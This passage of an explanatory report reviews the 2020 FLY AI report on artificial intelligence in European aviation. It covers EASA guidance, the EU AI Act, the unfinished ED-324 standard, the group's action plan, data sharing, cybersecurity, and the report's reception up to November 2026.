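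The FLY AI report acknowledges that in fully autonomous systems "the human may no longer be able to safely recover AI failures". Such systems need to be more robust or to have other contingency procedures. In a safety case, a developer cannot count the operator as a safeguard if the operator has no realistic chance of intervening. The SESAR strategy summarised in the report has the same difficulty. It states that humans will always initiate actions, but its highest levels of automation would remove them from selected control tasks.

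### Two meanings of trust

The group used "trust" to mean both reliance justified by evidence and staff's willingness to accept a tool. It used the first meaning when it defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It used the second when it called for methods of measuring users' trust and for training to create the trust needed "to facilitate acceptance of AI by human operators".

Staff may accept an unreliable tool because it is convenient, or reject a reliable one because it once embarrassed them. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed both over-trust and under-trust as risks. Training should therefore teach staff when to doubt a system, and should sometimes lower their trust in it.

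It is easier to measure whether people accept AI than whether they are justified in relying on it. EASA (2025) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI and found an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, and many feared a loss of skills. The survey measured attitudes, and some of the rejections may have been justified.

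For trustworthiness itself, the High Level Group had a ready-made checklist. Its annex lists the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group never applied them to its catalogue. Doing so would have raised practical questions, such as who may use footage of ground staff from Heathrow's aircraft-stand cameras, or who is responsible for an overload if the Maastricht tool wrongly predicts that a flight will skip a sector.

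### EASA's guidance and the EU AI Act

EASA has developed its approach through "concept papers", which guide applicants before binding rules exist. The first, in 2021, covered Level 1 AI, which assists people. The second, in March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team and the AI may act under human oversight. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third, which extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The comment period closed on 12 August.

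Learning assurance is central to this guidance. EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", and that the resulting system meets its requirements, handles new data and withstands disturbances. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to demonstrate these properties.

Binding rules are taking longer. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies to certified aviation products mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it makes aviation rules. These include human oversight, transparency, data governance and robustness, which overlap with the expert group's seven requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI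 Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, report that the EU moved machinery towards a similar arrangement in May 2026 by removing it from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. They warn that workers' safeguards are uncertain until the Commission writes replacements.

EASA is responding to the Act through rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published notice 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second notice in 2026 would build them into the rules for each part of aviation. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list Regulation 2017/373 among the rules to amend, along with those on controller licensing and ground equipment. The framework that the High Level Group considered fully appropriate will therefore need at least some additions.

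At the end of May 2026, EASA's public list showed no second AI notice. In September, EASA was still presenting notice 2025-07 as a proposal, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for each domain.

### The unfinished standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee published its statement of concerns in April 2021. Its main standard, ED-324, is to cover both aircraft and ground systems. EUROCONTROL hosted the Brussels meeting that completed the seventh draft, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*.

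The committee has repeatedly postponed publication of the standard. In 2025 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a target of December 2025. By August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

The first edition will also exclude the functions whose failure would be most serious. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level D, for those whose failure would have minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee could agree only on C and D, and that EASA will initially refuse learned components at A or B. The FAA has also started with less critical functions. It agreed on a way to certify a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, while the pilot makes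 the decision.

The two regulators want somewhat different evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process and covers the finished model too little. It wants applicants to measure the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and the completeness of its data. This emphasis on demonstrated performance partly resembles the licensing idea, although the FAA rejects the comparison with a person.

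The methods discussed in 2020 have fared as follows in the guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe.

| Method in the FLY AI report | Later treatment |
|---|---|
| Learning assurance | Core of both EASA's guidance and draft ED-324 |
| Testing | EASA wants results on independent data and measured limits on how well a model handles new cases |
| Explanation | EASA separates explanations for engineers from those for operators |
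| Formal methods | Under study as a way of meeting EASA's objectives |
| In-service experience | EASA wants data recording and monitoring; the FAA is starting with low-risk uses to gain experience |
| Licensing | No direct equivalent |
| Learning during use | Outside both regulators' initial approvals |

The High Level Group had taken the list from the standards committee, and EASA had published its first roadmap a month before the FLY AI report, so the overlap is not evidence that the group influenced the regulators.

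## The action plan, its reception and what came of it, March 2020 to November 2026

Certification was the part of the European Aviation AI High Level Group's programme that other bodies were already working on. Most of the rest depended on aviation organisations choosing to share data, train staff and pay for research. The group had built its argument around six "accelerators": data sharing, a federated infrastructure, human-machine teamwork and training, safe use, cyber resilience, and partnership. Its action plan regrouped the recommendations under seven headings, which roughly follow the stages of a project.

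| Heading in the action plan | Where it came from | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Data and AI infrastructure | Data sharing; federated infrastructure | Link existing data stores under common rules |
| Research and innovation | Human-machine teamwork; safe use; cyber resilience | Study teamwork, safety-critical uses and the detection of threats |
| Validation and standards | Data sharing; safe use; cyber resilience | Develop test methods, data standards and suitable safety cases |
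| Deployment | Cyber resilience; lessons from early projects | Start with cybersecurity and non-safety-critical uses |
| Communication | Partnership; lessons from early projects | Publicise benefits, share lessons and track new applications |
| Training and change management | Human-machine teamwork; cyber resilience | Train staff at every level |
| Partnership | Partnership | Build links with AI researchers and start-ups, and fund them |

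The group addressed most of these tasks to "the aviation/ATM community" and named no owner for any of them, including the one "immediate action", better protection of data sources. It also set no deadlines, budgets or measures of success, so nobody could later show, for example, that the community had failed to "enhance its communication on AI". The group wanted companies to cut development times "significantly" but gave neither a current average nor a target, and it asked for "sufficient" funding without giving an amount.

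A voluntary group could not have ordered most of this. EASA drafts the safety rules, the Commission controls EU research money, and airlines and airports decide whether to release their data. But members could have asked their own organisations for commitments, such as a year of flight records from an airline or training for a given number of staff at a control centre. The group made one clear promise in its own name, to "ensure the regular update of its report".

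### Cybersecurity first

The group wanted aviation to introduce AI first in cybersecurity and in work that was not safety-critical. Developers could build such tools quickly, and experience with them would help organisations prepare for harder uses. Cybersecurity also had a shortage of analysts, who had to search thousands of web pages for signs of a threat, many of them false or irrelevant. Tools for this already existed outside aviation, and the group thought the sector could adopt some at minimal cost.

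This makes sense for software that only alerts an analyst. But the group's list of uses also included isolating attacks and "automated cyber-defences", and software that wrongly cut off a stream of flight data could leave controllers without needed information. A tool like that should count as safety-critical, whichever department buys it. The group also wanted all of European aviation's security centres to use common tools. They could then share costs and warnings, but an attacker who got past the software at one centre could probably get past it at the others.

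AI also creates new weaknesses, and the group listed six kinds of attack on it:

| Attack | The group's description |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker inserts false or biased data, so that the model learns the wrong behaviour |
| "Data leakage" | An attacker modifies the training data, usually from inside the organisation |
| Adversarial inputs | An attacker adds noise that people cannot see but that changes the model's output |
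| Model leakage | An attacker copies a private model's behaviour and can then predict its output |
| Jitter-based attacks | An attacker puts data out of step, so that false operations hide real ones |
| Physical attacks | An attacker disturbs the processor with a laser, a flash of light or electromagnetic interference |

The group's definition of "data leakage" is unusual because it describes tampering, and it is hard to tell apart from data poisoning. Security specialists normally use the term for confidential data getting out, while machine-learning engineers use it for information from the test data getting into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. The group's definition also leaves the list without an entry for stolen training data, which would probably be an airline's first worry if asked to pool its records.

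EUROCONTROL's computer emergency team acted on this part of the plan early. According to ECAC News, by late 2021 the team had adapted an off-the-shelf language model to judge whether a leaked document concerned aviation. The tool saved analysts many hours, although the article does not give the share of relevant documents it missed. EUROCONTROL's *2025 Cyber Metrics for AI Workshop* brought in speakers from banking, telecommunications and NATO to discuss the accuracy, robustness and value of AI systems and how to compare models. The group's catalogue had lacked such common measures five years earlier.

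### Sharing data without giving up control

Most aviation organisations developed AI on their own data, and some were reluctant to share. Those that obtained data from elsewhere still had to prepare them. The group estimated, without citing a source, that anonymising, labelling and checking data took up to 60% of the time spent on an AI project. Even the word "airline" caused difficulties, since it could mean the company that sold the ticket, the one that flew the aircraft or the one that paid the air traffic charges. EUROCONTROL's delay analysts had built a scheme to convert the "dialects" of 120 airlines into standard delay codes.

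The group wrote that Europe would ideally have a single infrastructure for aviation data. Because several organisations were already building their own, including Airbus with Skywise and EASA with Data4Safety, the group proposed linking them in a federation. Developers could then share data and the work done to prepare it, and get computing power through the same network.

If preparation takes six months of a ten-month project and sharing halves that, the project takes seven months. The saving might be smaller because, as the group pointed out, data quality means fitness for a purpose. Records that are good enough for billing airlines may be too coarse for predicting take-off times, and somebody would have to prepare them again.

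Under the proposed rules, each owner would keep control of its stored data and decide who could use them. The group took this wording almost unchanged from Gaia-X, which Germany's economics ministry presented in October 2019 as a project to make European companies less dependent on large foreign cloud providers. Members of the federation would use open exchange standards and a common vocabulary, and would archive real-time data for training. "Federators" would collect and curate the data, and anyone who used the pool to generate new data would add those data to it.

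However, the group also wanted the community to collect "all available operational data". Its list included control-room voice recordings, airlines' passenger loads and crew rosters, and manufacturers' performance models. An owner with control over access can refuse, and an airline has good commercial reasons not to show its passenger loads to a competitor. The group relied on anonymisation to overcome this reluctance, but flights are hard to anonymise. Removing the airline's name from a record does little to hide its identity if the route and departure time remain, because public websites show which aircraft flew where.

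Skywise instead gave airlines that shared part of their data access to a much wider pool, and more than 100 airlines and major suppliers were taking part. Airbus could enforce these terms because it ran the platform. The group did not explain who would enforce such terms across a federation, or who would pay the federators.

### A trial in Athens

The Digital Sky Challenge of 2019, the last entry in the catalogue, was the group's best evidence that competitors would pool data. Twelve organisations, including EUROCONTROL, Lufthansa, Air France and Athens airport, supplied 759 million records from that summer. Fifty-six participants in 12 teams then had 48 hours at the airport to design products using the records.

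The organisers found it hardest to gather the data and settle the legal terms. They created a community to which providers could deliver data, but still needed many bilateral agreements on privacy and anonymisation. If each of 12 organisations had to sign with every other, they would need 66 agreements, while a common rulebook would need only 12 signatures. That difference is a good argument for the governance part of the group's proposal.

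The challenge was a much easier test than a permanent federation would be, because providers released only one season of past data for a weekend competition. They did not have to supply live data year after year, or risk a rival turning their records into a commercial product. The group called the challenge a "successful data exchange exercise", which is fair, but the entry does not describe any of the products the teams designed.

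### What happened to the federation

Four years later, Lopez (2024) wrote in *The evolution of AI in Aviation* that a single federated infrastructure "did not materialize" and that the existing platforms had specialised. DataBeacon, for example, began as a research platform for analysing private flight data securely and led to Victor5, a supplier of air traffic control and airport products. Lopez treated the single infrastructure as the group's proposal, although the group had called it an ideal and settled for linking the existing data stores. Lopez's account of separate, specialised platforms suggests that nobody had built those links either. Corry, describing the FLY AI event of November 2026, mentions tools from individual companies and air traffic control providers but no common data infrastructure.

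Gaia-X, the model the group was following, had faced doubts from the start. In April 2020 datascience.aero questioned how it could challenge a cloud industry that had earned over €30 billion in the last quarter of 2019.

EUROCONTROL meanwhile pursued a simpler form of sharing. According to ECAC News, in 2021 it was planning to let airlines query its forecasts of which flights might arrive too late for an airport's night curfew. An airline can use such a forecast without seeing anyone else's records, so the owners of the data have less to fear. But the airline cannot train its own model on those records, as the federation was meant to allow.

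### Training, partners and research

Aviation engineers had not learned about AI in their training, and experts were expensive to recruit. The group recommended hiring a few specialists and retraining existing staff, many of whom were good with numbers and already knew the business. It wanted courses for everyone from executives to regulators, and European master classes, but did not estimate how many people needed them or what they would cost. It also warned that general AI courses soon went out of date, so any programme would be a continuing expense.

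The group looked to AI4EU for partnerships. AI4EU was a Commission-funded platform that linked AI researchers and companies in 27 countries and had €3 million for small firms. The group also wanted more hackathons and research competitions to bring AI experts into aviation.

The plan left its clearest trace in research funding. A 2023 SESAR call for proposals, published on CORDIS, the Commission's research database, repeats several of the group's sentences, including the claim that AI could "radically influence or transform the aviation/ATM industry value chain". The SESAR Joint Undertaking had two participants in the group, so it may have been reusing text that its own staff helped to write. It had also funded AI projects before the group existed. By April 2024 it was listing projects on certification, digital assistants for controllers, and automatic changes to sector boundaries.

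### Reception

Most of the published response came from people connected with the report. Adina Vălean, the transport commissioner, called the report a "catalyst" in a message printed inside it. SESAR JU's announcement presented it as "a joint effort" of the whole sector. International Airport Review's *‘FLY AI’ report highlights potential of AI in European aviation* relayed the announcement and the main points of the action plan. In November 2020, AIhub carried an article by Benjamin Cramet and Sylvie Grand-Perret, two of EUROCONTROL's five participants.

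Independent criticism is scarce. The nearest thing to it came from datascience.aero, whose writers worked with aviation data. They judged the report the largest effort of its kind but far from complete, and added that many industries still struggled to find a strong enough business case for investing in AI. The group had no real answer to this, because it had not estimated the cost of its own recommendations or of the alternatives.

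SESAR's announcement lists the controllers' and technicians' federations, which might have been expected to object, among the contributors. At the Airspace World trade fair in 2026, a representative of IFATCA, the controllers' federation, argued that AI must remain a supportive tool and that developers should design systems together with controllers. The group had recommended much the same in 2020, but the representative was discussing AI in general rather than reviewing the report.

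### The pandemic and the capacity argument

The group had given a shortage of capacity as its first reason to act quickly. Within weeks of publication, few aircraft were flying and the shortage had disappeared. Traffic did not return to roughly its 2019 level until 2025. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2025) put flights in the year to mid-November at 99.9% of the 2019 figure, with the latest week 0.5% above it.

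The recovery was also uneven. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) forecast that traffic would grow by more than 3% in 2026, led by holiday travel in the south, but that several northern states would stay below their pre-pandemic levels. The capacity shortage has therefore returned, but not necessarily at the same control centres as in 2019.

Supporters of AI adjusted their case. Introducing the ECAC News issue on AI in late 2021, Rannia Leontaridi, Britain's director general for civil aviation, wrote of the need to scale capacity "up or down" with traffic. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on continuous growth. But the collapse in traffic was also a problem for machine learning, because a model trained on data from the busy years of 2018 and 2019 had no examples of a nearly empty network. This was an extreme case of the risk the group had warned of in relying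 on historical data.

### Webinars, forums and the promised update

The group and its partners held events instead of publishing new editions. A 2021 webinar series covered the action plan's subjects, and each webinar reached more than 4,000 people on average, according to ECAC News. EUROCONTROL's *FLY AI #4* (2021), for instance, announced a session on EASA's first guidance for trustworthy AI. Paul Bosman, the group's chair, concluded from the series, among other things, that AI would not replace people in air traffic management in the foreseeable future.

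The first FLY AI Forum followed in April 2023. EUROCONTROL organised it on behalf of the group, which by then had attracted "a wide community of users and AI practitioners". The second took place in Brussels on 29 and 30 April 2024. SESAR JU's published agenda lists EUROCAE, the standards body, as a new partner. It no longer lists Airbus, Heathrow, Honeywell or Thales separately, although the manufacturers' and airports' associations remain. Lopez noted the forum's emphasis on generative AI, including chatbots for passengers and software to interpret notices to pilots. The 2020 report had not discussed generative AI as a subject.

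The third forum, held on 22 and 23 April 2025, had generative AI in its title, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness' *Event Report*. The Technical University of Madrid (UPM) reports that a researcher used the session on societal and human aspects to present CODA, a project that uses predictions and measurements of controllers' brain and body activity to divide tasks between them and the software. CODA goes much further into human-machine teamwork than anything in the 2020 catalogue.

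The event of 12 and 13 November 2026, at EUROCONTROL's Innovation Hub in Brétigny-sur-Orge, near Paris, was directly about the report. According to Corry, participants worked on revising it in break-out sessions. Speakers from the Commission and the French AI company Mistral stressed the importance of Europe having its own AI. The original group had included no AI laboratory. IATA, Frequentis, the Austrian air traffic control provider and the German research centre DLR described what they had learned from moving prototypes into live operations.

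Bosman told the event that aviation had moved past "demystifying" AI, the first aim in the 2020 subtitle, and was now seeking practical benefits in traffic flow, cybersecurity and data analysis. The updated report is to be a strategic reference for adopting AI across air traffic management. Corry does not list its chapters, but the event's sessions covered delay prediction, cooperation between controllers and AI, certification, and lessons from deployment. It is not clear whether the new action plan will have owners and deadlines.

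No new edition had appeared by the time of the event, more than six and a half years after the group promised regular updates. The organisers aimed to publish the final version in the first quarter of 2027.
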